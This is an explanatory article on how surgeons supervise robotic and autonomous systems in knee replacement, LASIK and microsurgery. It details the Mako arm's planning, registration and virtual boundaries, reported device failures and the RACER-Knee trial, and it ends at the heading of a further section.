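# Robot-Assisted and Autonomous Surgery: How Surgeons Supervise Machines in Knee Replacement, LASIK and Microsurgery

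## The parts of an operation a machine can take over

In robotic surgery, a computer-controlled machine holds, guides or moves an instrument in the patient's body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its first surgical robot, an arm that positioned the camera, in 1993. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) counted 49 different surgical robots with an FDA clearance between 2015 and 2023. Surgeons had used the best known of them, the da Vinci, in more than ten million procedures by early 2022 (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*).

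The term "robot-assisted surgery" is used for very different arrangements. In the strict sense, the surgeon makes or directly guides each movement of the tool, and the machine steadies, scales or limits that movement. In supervised execution, the machine moves or fires the tool by itself, following a plan the surgeon has approved, while the surgeon watches and can stop it. In autonomous surgery, the machine also chooses what to do next.

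Machines do quite different work in knee replacement, LASIK and microsurgery. In a knee replacement, a surgeon saws the worn surfaces off the thigh bone and shin bone and fits artificial ones of metal and plastic. A robot may confine the saw's movement. In LASIK, which corrects eyesight, the surgeon lifts a thin flap at the front of the cornea, the eye's clear window, and an ultraviolet laser fires by itself to remove a computed pattern of tissue underneath. Microsurgery is done under a microscope on structures such as blood vessels a millimetre across. Even a skilled surgeon's hand tremor is large compared with such a target, and a robot can shrink the surgeon's movements. To compare how much these machines do, we first have to break an operation into parts.

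### Four functions and one bone cut

The usual way to describe which parts of an operation a machine can take over comes from *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC/TR 60601-4-1), a 2017 technical report. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical products, produced it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. Their working group first met in 2011 and wanted to define what makes a medical device a robot. Its starting definition required "a degree of autonomy", but the group soon noticed that much equipment not called a robot also has some autonomy. It therefore decided to describe autonomy separately, using four functions: monitoring, generating an option, selecting an option and executing it.

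The list is older than surgical robotics. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, objected that researchers had traditionally given each task either to the human or to the machine. They split the task into the same four functions and assigned each one to a person, a computer or both. They reasoned that sharing the work between person and computer could keep the operator involved, and so more aware of what is going on.

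In a knee replacement performed by hand, one of the surgeon's cuts removes the worn end of the thigh bone and leaves a flat face for the implant. The surgeon first generates options for this cut, which could lie a millimetre or two higher or lower and tilt a few degrees either way. Each choice changes how the leg lines up and how tight the ligaments are afterwards. The surgeon then selects one option, such as removing nine millimetres of bone with a cut at right angles to the line from hip to knee. To execute the cut, the surgeon pins a slotted metal block to the bone and pushes a power saw's blade through the slot.

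Monitoring has no single place in this sequence. It starts with the X-rays and the look into the open joint, before there are any options to choose from. It goes on during the cut, as the surgeon watches the blade, feels for the drop in resistance at the far side and minds the ligaments. Afterwards the surgeon checks that the face is flat. (The metal block, incidentally, limits where the blade can go, but it has taken over none of the four functions. It senses nothing, and the surgeon decided where to pin it.)

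A machine could take over any one of these four parts and leave the others to the surgeon. Software could work out candidate cutting planes from a scan and let the surgeon choose. It could also present one plane as the default, which would take over part of the choice, since a surgeon who accepts a default has arguably chosen less than one who began with an empty screen. A motorised arm could drive the saw along a plane that the surgeon drew. A tracking camera could cut the saw's power when the leg shifts, while the surgeon still pushes the saw by hand.

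A machine can also take over some of these functions without any moving parts. One of the technical report's worked examples is the automated external defibrillator, the device in public buildings that treats cardiac arrest with an electric shock. In the common semi-automatic kind, the machine reads the heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is needed, a task that would otherwise require medical judgement, and a bystander presses the button.

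Saying that "the surgeon decides" means little without saying how large the decision is, because a surgeon and a machine can both select actions at different scales. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) uses the four functions to divide the work between a surgeon and a proposed AI assistant for surgery through an endoscope, a camera on a tube. The surgeon would select the task, and the system would select only among small movements, within limits approved beforehand. The surgeon could override the system at any moment. In the bone cut, similarly, the surgeon might select the plane while a robot selects the number and order of passes with the cutter.

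There is also no agreed way to combine the functions into a score. The technical report describes three methods of grading a device (descriptive, binary and weighted). Chinzei, who led the group that drafted the first international safety standard for surgical robots, notes in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (2019) that the report gives no way to convert grades between methods.

### Automatic and autonomous

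In surgical robotics, an automatic machine carries out a fixed plan, while an autonomous machine chooses the plan or changes it. The two words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech.

*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, distinguishes automatic from autonomous systems by how much change they can cope with. An automatic system behaves predictably. It makes small corrections to suit conditions, but fails if conditions vary too much. An autonomous system can make large adaptations because it plans its task, which takes wider knowledge of the subject than an automatic system contains. For example, a motorised saw is automatic if it follows a stored path and moves that path by two millimetres when the leg moves by two millimetres. If this saw meets a cyst where the plan assumed solid bone, it can only carry on or stop, whereas an autonomous saw would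 work out a different cut and make it.

The IEC defines these terms differently. It uses "automatic" for capabilities that work without the operator's intervention under specified conditions. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and "autonomous" as having full autonomy. By this definition, the saw that follows the leg already has a little autonomy, because it senses and responds. The technical report recommends against using "automatic" for any degree of autonomy. It also advises care with "autonomous", which people use to mean "highly autonomous" without specifying the degree.

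For surgery, the distinction that Attanasio and colleagues draw is more useful because it depends on where medical judgement comes in. A laser that follows small eye movements makes constant corrections, but none of them changes what the surgeon intended for the cornea. The distinction has to be applied to each stage of an operation separately. Software might devise the whole plan from a scan the week before, and a robot might then follow that plan without changing anything. Such a system would be autonomous, or close to it, at the planning stage but only automatic at the operating table.

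### Who moves the tool

Execution deserves a closer look, because machines share it with surgeons in several ways and the names are easy to confuse.

An active robot drives the cutting tool itself. Chinzei's example is ROBODOC, an orthopaedic surgery robot. The cutter's path comes from three-dimensional images of the patient's anatomy. The operator approves the path, then monitors whether the system works correctly.

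Other robots move only when the surgeon pushes them. The surgeon grips and moves the tool at the end of the arm, while the arm steadies the tool or resists when it reaches a virtual boundary, a limit set in software. The arm guides the tool roughly as the slot in the metal block did, but it relies on a computer to track the bone's position.

Dentistry uses both types. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes robots that guide and constrain a drill held by the clinician, and others that drill by themselves under supervision. It divides the second group into "semi-active" robots, which need the clinician to place the arm in the patient's mouth before the automated drilling begins, and active robots, which can move to the site on their own. Knee surgeons often use "semi-active" differently, to mean a robot that the surgeon pushes against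 a boundary.

In teleoperation, the surgeon moves a pair of handles, usually at a console, and instruments on the robot's arms copy the movement without the surgeon touching them. The da Vinci works this way. A computer between the handles and the instruments can filter out tremor and apply motion scaling. At a ratio of five to one, a hand movement of ten millimetres moves the instrument tip two millimetres. Attanasio and colleagues stress that the machine makes no decisions in plain teleoperation, so the surgeon keeps complete control.

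Whether a surgeon pushes a robot or teleoperates it, the tool stops advancing when the surgeon's hand stops. An active robot keeps moving the tool until the path ends or something halts it. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, call the first kind of control continuous and the second discrete. With discrete control, the surgeon starts the task, watches it and steps in if necessary.

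### The scale from no autonomy to full autonomy

Continuous and discrete control come from an editorial in which Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, on the model of the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues later adapted the scale to surgery by writing down who generates, selects, executes and monitors at each step. With small differences between versions, the levels are these:

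- Level 0, no autonomy: the surgeon plans and makes every movement, and no machine guides or limits it.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the surgeon controls the tool continuously, and the machine steadies, guides or restrains it.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the surgeon specifies a task and starts it, and the machine carries it out.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the machine proposes plans for the particular patient, the surgeon picks or revises one, and the machine carries it out.
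- Level 4, high autonomy: the machine also picks the plan, and the surgeon approves it and supervises.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the machine plans and performs the whole operation and needs neither approval nor help.

Versions of the autonomy scale define some levels differently. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at Level 0 because the robot's output is still the surgeon's own desired motion. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 1 and reserve Level 0 for surgery without a robot. Yang and colleagues describe a Level 3 robot as able to work "without close oversight", while Nagy and Haidegger call the same level "supervised autonomy".

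A larger problem is that the scale assumes machines acquire the four functions in a fixed order. The machine gains execution at Level 2, generating options at Level 3 and selecting among them at Level 4, and at Level 5 it no longer needs the surgeon's approval. Engineers don't have to build the functions in that order. A system could work out a detailed plan from a patient's scan and then leave the surgeon to push the saw. It would generate options like a Level 3 robot but execute like a Level 1 robot, so neither level would fully describe it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* makes a similar criticism about clinical robots in general and recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who holds authority over it.

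A higher level of autonomy does not necessarily mean a higher risk, nor a lower level a lower risk. Chinzei regards this as one of the technical report's most important messages. According to the report, the airline industry has often added autonomy to control risk, but in numerous cases the added autonomy was a major contributor to a fatal accident. Lee and colleagues say that risk ultimately depends on the procedure. For example, a robot that harvests hair follicles by itself can do less damage than a hand-held saw a centimetre from an artery.

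Of the four functions, monitoring fits the scale least well. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the robot monitors its own actions from Level 2 upwards, but the surgeon may supervise at any level, so both may be monitoring at once. How useful the surgeon's supervision is depends on what the surgeon can still change. The surgeon can redraw a proposed plan on the screen before anything has happened to the patient, but cannot put back bone that a cutter has removed or corneal tissue that a laser has vaporised. If the machine removes the wrong tissue, the surgeon can only stop it before the error grows or repair the damage by some other means.

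To stop a machine, the surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, decide that it is serious and reach the control, and then the machine has to come to rest. If all this takes one second, a cutter advancing at five millimetres a second will travel another five millimetres. For robots in keyhole surgery, Chinzei divides the duty between the operator, who must monitor the movement continuously, and the equipment, which must stop quickly on the operator's command. How well people can keep up that kind of watch is a separate and hard problem. The main thing to find out about any machine in an operating room is which of the four functions it performs, and whether the surgeon can reverse what it does in time.

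## How the Mako robot plans a knee replacement and confines the saw

The Mako is a robotic arm that holds a bone saw. The surgeon pushes the saw, and the arm resists when the saw reaches a virtual boundary around the planned cut. Stryker, which makes the Mako, says on its marketing page *Introducing Mako SmartRobotics™* that the system has been used in more than 1.5 million knee and hip operations in 43 countries.

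The arm descends from one that MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory developed in the 1990s. Researchers there had it throw and catch baseballs, according to MIT Technology Review. The arm uses tension cables and low-friction bearings instead of gears, so it feels weightless in the hand. Mako Surgical, a Florida company, added a cutter, and in 2005 the FDA allowed the system onto the US market for partial knee replacement, in which the surgeon resurfaces only part of the joint. The company called its operations MAKOplasty, as Barbella (2011) noted, after "arthroplasty", the medical term for joint replacement. The name is a trademark, not a separate technique, though surgeons still use it in papers. Stryker bought the company in 2013, and the first total knee replacement with the system took place in 2016, according to a Stryker timeline.

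For a partial knee replacement, the arm carries a burr, a small spinning cutter that hollows out a bed for the implant. A total knee implant needs flat bone surfaces, so the arm carries a saw. Much of the public detail about the total knee operation comes from the manual for software version 1.0. The FDA (2025) has since cleared version 3.0, so the screens have changed, but later filings describe the same basic arrangement.

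### From the scan to a plan

Before the operation, the patient has a CT scan of the hip, knee and ankle. The scan must include all three joints because surgeons measure the cuts against two lines, one from hip to knee and the other from knee to ankle.

A Mako product specialist, who represents Stryker, then segments the scan, marking what is bone so that software can build a three-dimensional model. In the cases that *Revision Total Knee Arthroplasty Using Robotic Arm Technology* describes, the specialist was also present during the scanning, because movement or metal in the leg can spoil the images. According to Stryker's 2016 *Mako TKA Surgical Guide* (TKA stands for total knee arthroplasty), the specialist also marks the landmarks, such as the centre of the hip and the bumps on either side of the ankle, and the surgeon reviews them. Every angle in the plan depends on these points. On a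 shin bone 350 millimetres long, an ankle mark six millimetres too far to one side tilts the reference line by about one degree.

The first position of the virtual implant follows a rule, and by default the software measures from the less worn side of the knee. *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based robotic assistance* starts with a plan to remove seven millimetres of bone from the end and the back of the thigh bone, whatever angle results, and allows one millimetre for cartilage. Stryker's guide offers a display that allows two millimetres. The model shows bone but not cartilage, so someone has to choose which estimate of cartilage thickness to use.

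The surgeon can then change the implant's size, depth and rotation about three axes. Surgeons also set their own limits. In *Comparable clinical outcomes in functionally aligned computer‐assisted and image‐based robotic assisted total knee arthroplasty*, they allowed the shin-bone component to tilt by up to four degrees in the bow-legged direction and two in the knock-kneed direction. The software displays a warning if the front cut would notch the thigh bone, which makes a later fracture more likely. It can predict notching only if the scan extends far enough up the bone.

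At this stage, the specialist and the software generate most of the first plan, and the surgeon accepts or changes it. Everything is still reversible, and the surgeon will also revise the plan during the operation, after opening the knee and testing its ligaments.

### Pins, trackers and registration

In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee and drives pins into the thigh bone and the shin bone. *Surgical technique of robotic arm-assisted total knee arthroplasty via the lateral parapatellar approach* describes two pins in each bone, each 3.2 millimetres thick and passing through both walls of the bone. Each pair of pins carries an array, a small frame with reflective discs. An infrared camera on a stand tracks these two arrays and a third on the base of the robot. The specialist usually works the computer. Mako Surgical's *RIO® Technical User Guide*, written for an earlier model,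 called this person the "Sales Specialist".

Older robots held the bone still, so they didn't need to track it. The Acrobot, a British knee robot that also let the surgeon push the cutter against a computed boundary, needed the leg fixed in place. With the Mako, the surgeon can bend the knee during the operation, and the computer moves the model and the planned cuts along with the bone.

To do this, the computer has to match the bone on the table to the bone in the scan, a step called registration. The surgeon swings the leg at the hip, which lets the software calculate the centre of the joint, and touches the bumps at the ankle with a tracked probe. Then the surgeon touches a series of points on the exposed bone, 40 of them in the comparison of computer-assisted and image-based surgery mentioned above. The usual calculation looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring the touched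 points as close as possible to the surface of the model. It minimises

Σ |R pᵢ + t − mᵢ|²

where pᵢ is a point that the surgeon touched and mᵢ is the nearest point on the model. The surgeon decides where to touch and whether to accept the match, and the computer works out the fit.

A match can be wrong by a shift or a rotation. If the computer places the whole bone one millimetre too low, every cut is one millimetre out. A rotation moves a cut more the farther the cut lies from the point about which the model has turned. At a distance r, an error of angle θ moves the cut by about r × sin θ. One degree at 40 millimetres moves it by 40 × 0.0175, or 0.7 millimetres, and three degrees would move it by 2.1 millimetres. The rotation also tilts the face of the cut by the same angle, which puts the patient's leg out of alignment by that angle.

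A small mistake in placing the probe can cause errors of this size. Suppose the surgeon touches points that all lie within 20 millimetres of each other, and those at one end are off by 0.35 millimetres because the probe rested on cartilage instead of bone. The fitted model could turn by 0.35/20 of a radian, or one degree. If the points were spread over 60 millimetres, the same mistake would turn the model by a third of a degree and move the far edge of the cut by only about 0.2 millimetres, so surgeons spread the points out. A close fit can still be wrong, because the touched points can fit a rounded surface in more than one position.

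The system has separate checks for the registration and for movement of the arrays. After registration, the surgeon can check the match by touching the bone again with the probe and seeing on the screen whether its tip lies on the surface of the model. The surgeon also sets a small metal marker, called a checkpoint, in each bone. Touching it later shows whether the array has moved on the bone since registration. But a checkpoint cannot reveal a registration that was wrong from the start, because the array and the marker would still be in the same places relative to each other. A third checkpoint, on the saw blade, tests whether the array on the robot's base has shifted.

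*Method and apparatus for controlling a haptic device* (Moses, Quaid and Kang, 2012), a Mako patent, describes a design in which the computer calculates the blade's position from the array on the base, the angles of the arm's joints and the known shape of the tool. The camera therefore does not need to follow the saw directly while it cuts. Each step can introduce error. If four steps each had an independent error of half a millimetre (an illustrative figure), the typical total would be √(4 × 0.5²), or one millimetre.

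### Balancing the ligaments

CT shows bone well but shows little about how tight the ligaments are. So the surgeon tests the knee by hand, first almost straight and then bent to a right angle, pushing the shin to one side and then the other to open the joint. Since the arrays show where both bones are, the computer can calculate the gap that the planned cuts would leave on each side.

The gap has to hold the implant. *Arthrofibrosis in Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty* puts the thinnest combination of parts at 17.9 millimetres: 8.5 for the thigh-bone part, 3.2 for the metal plate on the shin bone and 6.2 for the plastic between them. The surgeons in that study aimed for gaps of 18 to 21 millimetres. In *Comparison of Outcomes Between Functionally and Mechanically Aligned Total Knee Arthroplasty*, the target on the inner side was 18 to 19 millimetres with the knee either straight or bent, and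 the outer side could be one or two millimetres looser.

Suppose the computer shows 18 millimetres with the leg straight but 16 with the knee bent. Taking more off the shin bone would widen both gaps. Taking two millimetres more off the back of the thigh bone would widen only the bent one, so the surgeon moves the virtual implant forward by that amount and looks at the numbers again. No bone has gone yet. (The surgeon can also cut the shin bone first, test the knee again and only then settle the cuts on the thigh bone.)

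In the manual method, the gaps the computer measures depend on how hard the surgeon pushes, and a harder push gives a wider gap in the same knee. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* reports that the Mako has had sensors for use during surgery since 2021, but the surgeon still has to decide how tight the knee should be. Once satisfied, the surgeon approves the plan and the system saves it, before the arm has done anything. This is probably the step where the surgeon's judgement matters most.

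### The approach and the cut

When the surgeon brings the saw near the knee and holds down the trigger, the arm moves by itself. Its motors turn the blade into the plane of the next cut and carry it to a line about 20 millimetres from the bone. *Systems and methods for haptic control of a surgical tool* (Otto, Iorgulescu and colleagues, 2019), another Mako patent, describes how the movement stops or the arm goes slack if the surgeon lets go of the trigger, so the surgeon can halt the arm if tissue or an instrument is in the way. The patent also describes virtual walls in front of the bone, in case the surgeon keeps pushing the saw forwards before starting the alignment.

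This is a brief period of supervised execution in an otherwise robot-assisted operation. Official descriptions tend to leave it out. Stryker's summary for the FDA, reproduced in Innolitics' *Mako Total Knee Application* (2026), describes the arm as a tool holder that works by "passively constraining" the preparation of the bone, which fits the cutting but hardly the approach. Still, the movement ends short of the bone, so the surgeon can usually undo a mistake at this stage.

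After the alignment, the system switches to cutting mode and powers the saw. The surgeon pushes it through the bone, choosing the speed, the pressure and the sweep of the blade. The arm supplies no forward motion. Five cuts shape the end of the thigh bone and one takes off the top of the shin bone. The surgeon chooses the order beforehand, and in newer software can move on to the next cut by double-clicking the trigger, according to a Stryker technique sheet.

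### How the virtual boundary works

Engineers also call a virtual boundary a virtual fixture. Moses and colleagues cite Rosenberg's doctoral thesis of 1994, on how such fixtures helped people control robots from a distance. A virtual fixture can keep a tool out of a forbidden region or keep it inside a permitted one. The Mako does the second, as Westrich, a New York surgeon whom Stryker pays as a consultant, explains in *What is "haptics" and why does it matter with Mako?*

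For each cut in a total knee replacement, the permitted zone is a thin, flat slab. The implant plan sets the slab's position, and the slab's outline follows the metal cutting block that surgeons use when they fit the same implant by hand. The surgeon can move the blade freely inside the slab. The computer represents the blade as a set of points, eleven in one version by Otto and colleagues, and checks their positions against the slab. Because of vibration, a blade two millimetres thick may cut a slot of 2.5 millimetres, so the computer shifts the slab slightly to put the cut surface of the bone where the plan has it.

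If the surgeon pushes the tool past the edge, the computer finds the point where the tool ought to be and measures the distance d back to it. The motors then push back with a force of roughly

F = k × d

where k is the stiffness of the boundary. The patent by Moses and colleagues gives a value for one version of the device: 20 newtons per millimetre. A surgeon who leans on the edge with a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, would sink half a millimetre into it. At 20 newtons the tool would be one millimetre deep. At 22.5 newtons, or 1.125 millimetres, the computer cuts the power to the tool. These numbers come from an application filed in 2007, when the Mako was a partial-knee robot with a burr, so they should not be read as the settings of the arm in hospitals today.

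The real calculation has a second term, which makes the arm resist speed as well as depth and stops it from bouncing off the boundary. Both terms use the boundary's position relative to the bone, so if the leg moves five millimetres, the boundary moves with it.

The designers accepted a virtual wall much softer than the metal slot of a cutting block. Their arm measures position and responds with force, a method called impedance control. The alternative, admittance control, measures how hard the surgeon pushes and responds with movement. According to the patent, admittance control can produce stiffer walls more easily, but the arm moves less well in free space and is less stable when the tool meets something hard, such as bone. The surgeon spends most of the cut inside the permitted zone, so an arm that moves easily there but has a slightly springy boundary seems a sensible choice.

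The robot supplements the force with sound and colour. The screen shows the bone still to be removed in green and turns red where the tool has gone too deep. The surgeon can also switch to free mode, which cuts the power to the saw and then releases the constraint. To end a cut, the surgeon can simply let go of the trigger or stop pushing.

### The final check

After making the cuts, the surgeon fits trial parts and bends the knee while the screen shows the gaps and the range of movement. If the knee is too tight, the surgeon can release some ligament, cut more bone or choose a thinner plastic insert. If the gap is too wide, a thicker insert can take up some of the slack.

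Several steps remain entirely manual. The surgeon prepares the slot for the implant's keel in the shin bone, drills the peg holes in the thigh bone, deals with the kneecap and fixes the final parts in place. The plan includes the sideways position of the thigh-bone part, but the surgeon ultimately sets it when drilling the holes. The pins and checkpoints come out last.

### Cutting guides and handheld robots

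Other knee robots divide the work differently. The arm of Zimmer Biomet's ROSA holds a slotted cutting block in the planned position, and the surgeon cuts through the slot with an ordinary saw. The steel block, rather than a motor, limits the blade's movement. In a version that the FDA cleared in November 2025, tracking keeps the block in line with the moving leg, so the surgeon no longer has to pin it to the bone, according to Zimmer Biomet (2025). This version can also generate a plan automatically from a profile of the surgeon's preferences, but its arm still does not cut.

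Some robotic tools are handheld and don't need a large arm. With Smith & Nephew's CORI, the surgeon holds a motorised burr while a camera tracks the burr and the bone. The surgeon can move the tool freely, but it retracts or slows the burr at the edge of the planned shape. Moses and colleagues, who were describing a competitor's product, criticised a predecessor of CORI for interrupting the surgeon and leaving a rough surface. THINK Surgical's TMINI corrects for the surgeon's hand movements more directly, using a motorised tip so that pins enter the bone in the planned plane. The surgeon then attaches a cutting guide to the pins and saws by hand.

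All of these systems depend on registration, so a registration error can lead any of them to work accurately in the wrong place. They differ in how the surgeon can notice the error. A surgeon using a slotted block can see it sitting at an odd angle before the saw starts, whereas the Mako's boundary is visible only on the screen.

### How it can go wrong

Loose pins are the most awkward problem because the system can keep working normally. If someone knocks the array on the thigh bone and it turns by one degree, the virtual boundary turns with it. The far edge of a cut 40 millimetres away then moves by 0.7 millimetres, as it would after a bad registration. The arm still resists as firmly as before, but in the wrong place. A sudden knock may set off an alarm, since the system cuts the saw's power when an array moves too fast. The patent by Moses and colleagues puts the limit at about 40 millimetres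 per second for the thigh bone and 26 for the shin bone. A pin that works loose slowly in soft bone would stay well below these limits, and the surgeon would find out only by touching the checkpoint again.

If the leg slips off the table, the system described in the patent switches off both the saw and the boundary. A boundary that followed the falling leg would make the arm drag the saw downwards to keep it inside. If the machine itself has a fault, the system instead cuts the power to the saw and the arm and locks the brakes.

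The same is true when a person or an instrument blocks the camera, or blood covers a reflective disc. In the patent's design, the saw loses power immediately. If the tool is not touching the boundary, the surgeon can move the arm freely and withdraw it. If the surgeon is pressing against the boundary, it stays in place for about a second in case the view clears. Removing it at once could make the surgeon's hand lurch forward. In this situation the machine monitors and stops itself faster than a person could, and the stop usually causes only a short delay.

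These alarms compare the saw with the plan, so they can't detect a bad plan. If someone has marked a landmark wrongly or chosen a poor angle, the arm will still guide the saw accurately along the planned cut. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) describes a case in which staff had assigned a scan to the wrong side of the body, and a mismatch at registration exposed the error before anyone cut. A plan for the correct leg with a three-degree tilt would not have produced that mismatch.

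Soft tissue is another weak point, because the system tracks only the two bones and the robot, not ligaments, tendons, blood vessels or the retractors that hold tissue aside. The boundary keeps the blade from running far past the bone, which should protect the tissue behind it, though it takes trials to show whether patients actually suffer less damage. If a ligament slips into the permitted zone, the arm resists no more than it does for bone, so the surgeon has to see or feel the ligament there.

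The blade can also bend. The computer calculates the blade's position from the joints of the arm and assumes that the blade is straight. In hard bone, a thin blade may flex away from the plane even when the handle is in the right place. A surgeon can catch this by checking the cut surface, but only after making the cut.

### What the reports of failures count

Rowe and Rowe searched the database of Australia's medicines and devices regulator for problems with joint-replacement robots reported between July 2012 and December 2025. They found 140 reports, 45 of them about the Mako. Nine of those 45 described cuts beyond the planned limits, typically 1.5 to 3 millimetres too deep, even though the boundary was active. Six concerned registration or setup. In two, the arm locked during the cut. Two involved the burr or its handpiece, and in one of these the burr came off its motor, kept spinning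 and damaged the thigh bone. The Mako reports also cover hip replacements, and three described fractures of the hip socket.

The nine deep cuts are the most interesting because, on the patent's figures, the saw should lose power just over a millimetre past the boundary. A cut three millimetres too deep suggests that this protection failed or, perhaps more likely, that the computer had the wrong position for the boundary or the blade. In at least some cases the team had to restart the system or "re-home" the arm, which means resetting the sensors in its joints. A wrong joint reading could explain a deep cut, because the computer would misjudge the blade's position while the wall still felt normal to the surgeon. The reports are too brief to establish the cause.

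Reports on other robots described different problems. Of 46 reports on ROSA, 27 described a cut that differed from the plan, such as one planned at 9.5 millimetres that measured 13. Of 33 reports on CORI and its predecessor NAVIO, 11 described the same software fault, in which the system did not warn that the front cut would notch the thigh bone. A surgeon who is used to the warning may take its absence to mean that the plan is safe.

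The 45 reports for the Mako and 46 for ROSA don't show which robot fails more often, because Rowe and Rowe had no reliable count of how often surgeons used each system. Manufacturers and other industry sources filed 137 of the 140 reports, and hospitals filed three. Seven of the notch-warning reports arrived on one day, which suggests that a company sent them as a batch. Most reports did not identify the operation.

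The categories are unreliable too. The database put only nine of the 27 ROSA reports about inaccurate cuts under "output problem" and spread the rest across seven other headings. It filed 19 of the 45 Mako reports under usability and human factors. That label gives little idea of whether a person slipped, the screen misled them or the equipment was at fault, though it might suggest careless surgeons. The descriptions are more informative than the code totals, but Rowe and Rowe could identify patterns in only 22 of the 45 Mako reports.

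American figures differ again. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021 in the FDA's MAUDE database. Hardware failure during surgery accounted for 304 of the 546 events described, or 55.7 per cent. Manufacturers and hospitals must report suspected problems to MAUDE, and doctors and patients may. A report does not establish that the device caused the harm. Hardware faults may well be over-represented, because a broken part is easier to notice and report than a cut that is one degree out.

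Such databases can show that a kind of failure occurs, but not how likely it is to happen to a particular patient. For example, they establish that saws and burrs have gone past the Mako's planned limits. Australian hospitals have had to report device problems themselves since March 2026, so future counts should depend less on manufacturers. The added reports alone will probably make the counts rise.

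## What trials of robot-assisted knee replacement found

Trials are needed to find out whether patients do better with a robot than without one, because reports of failures cannot show this. The largest masked trial of that question, RACER-Knee, appeared in *The Lancet* in August 2026. Helen Parsons, Andrew Metcalfe and colleagues compared knee replacement using the Mako arm with the same operation using conventional instruments (an ordinary saw and slotted metal blocks). The robot brought the leg closer to its planned alignment, but patients in both groups reported much the same results a year later.

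### How RACER-Knee worked

The trial enrolled 339 patients and 33 surgeons at ten UK hospitals. All the surgeons had used the Mako robot before (Vaishya, 2026, *RACER-Knee Trial*), so beginners' mistakes should not have worsened its results. On the day of surgery, a computer assigned 168 patients to the robot and 171 to conventional instruments, balancing the groups by surgeon, hospital, and patients' age and weight.

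Neither the patients nor the people who assessed them knew which operation each patient had received. The robot's tracking pins leave small wounds in the shin, so surgeons made the same one-centimetre cuts in patients who had no pins, according to ISRCTN (2020), the trial's entry in a public register. The teams also used extra draping and kept the method out of the operation notes. Masking matters here because the main result was the patient's own opinion of the knee, and patients who know that a robot helped may expect a better knee and report one.

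The investigators wanted to separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the planning, so every patient in both groups had the CT scan that the Mako needs, and the surgeon received a three-dimensional plan for each of them. Both groups also got the same cemented implant, Stryker's Triathlon. Outside a trial, conventional surgery relies on two-dimensional X-rays, according to NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on treatments and their cost. RACER-Knee was therefore a fair test of the arm and its tracking, but not of everything a hospital gets when it buys a Mako, because any benefit from the CT plan would have gone to both groups.

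The main measure was the Forgotten Joint Score, a questionnaire about how often patients notice the artificial joint in daily life. It runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the patient notices the joint less. The investigators recruited enough patients to detect a difference of 12 points, which they regarded as large enough to matter. They originally listed the score at several dates as the main outcome. In January 2023, about a year before recruitment ended, they narrowed this to the score at 12 months.

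### What the investigators found

After 12 months the average score was 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was −1.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval −7.5 to 4.5), slightly in favour of conventional instruments. The data are compatible with a small benefit from the robot or a somewhat larger harm, but an average benefit of 12 points is unlikely. Pain, walking and general quality of life didn't differ meaningfully between the groups either.

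An average can hide a benefit to a few people. If the robot spared one patient in ten a badly placed implant and raised that patient's score by 30 points, the average would rise by only three points, which is inside the interval. For this reason, Vaishya suggests looking at the patients with the lowest scores.

The robot made operations modestly more precise. The angle of the leg from hip to ankle differed from the plan by an average of 2.0 degrees with the robot and 2.8 degrees without it. That 0.8-degree difference amounts to about five millimetres at the ankle. Operations with the robot took 10.5 minutes longer on average and cost about £950 more.

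Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event (HealthDay, 2026), and the investigators concluded that the robot was as safe as the usual method. But with so few events, the trial could not have detected a rare harm such as a fracture through a pin hole, which the investigators had expected in fewer than one patient in 1,000.

The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, paid for the trial. Stryker covered the extra costs of the robotic operations but took no part in analysing or interpreting the results, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. HealthDay notes that several investigators disclosed ties to device companies, which would be more worrying if the trial had favoured the robot.

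### Why a more accurate cut need not help

A robot brings the actual cut closer to the planned one, but the patient's result depends on how close the cut is to the best one for that knee, and nobody knows exactly where that is. Many surgeons aim for mechanical alignment, with the cuts at right angles to the bones' long axes so that the leg ends up straight. Others prefer functional alignment, tilting the cuts, within limits, to suit the patient's anatomy and ligaments. In the RACER-Knee trial, each surgeon chose which alignment to use.

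Suppose that a surgeon's target is typically three degrees away from the best position, and that this error is independent of the error in cutting. (The three degrees are an invented figure.) With the cutting errors from RACER-Knee, the typical total is

√(3² + 2.8²) = 4.1 degrees by hand

√(3² + 2.0²) = 3.6 degrees with the robot

The robot reduced the cutting error by 29 per cent but the total error by only 12 per cent. The knee may also tolerate a degree or two of error in any direction, in which case the patient would not feel the improvement.

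Edward Davis, who led the trial with Metcalfe, calls the results "by no means a condemnation of the robotic systems" and argues that precision could prove useful once surgeons understand the ideal position for each patient. The arithmetic partly supports him, because with a perfect target the patient would get the full benefit of the robot's 29 per cent. But unless someone specifies the better targets in advance, anyone can explain away a disappointing result by blaming the target.

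A trial could test Davis's argument by dividing patients into four groups, with a personal or a standard target and with or without the robot. If he is right, the robot should help more when the target is personal:

(robot − hand, personal target) − (robot − hand, standard target) > 0

Estimating this difference between differences as precisely as the simple effect of the robot takes about four times as many patients.

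### RASKAL and the choice of target

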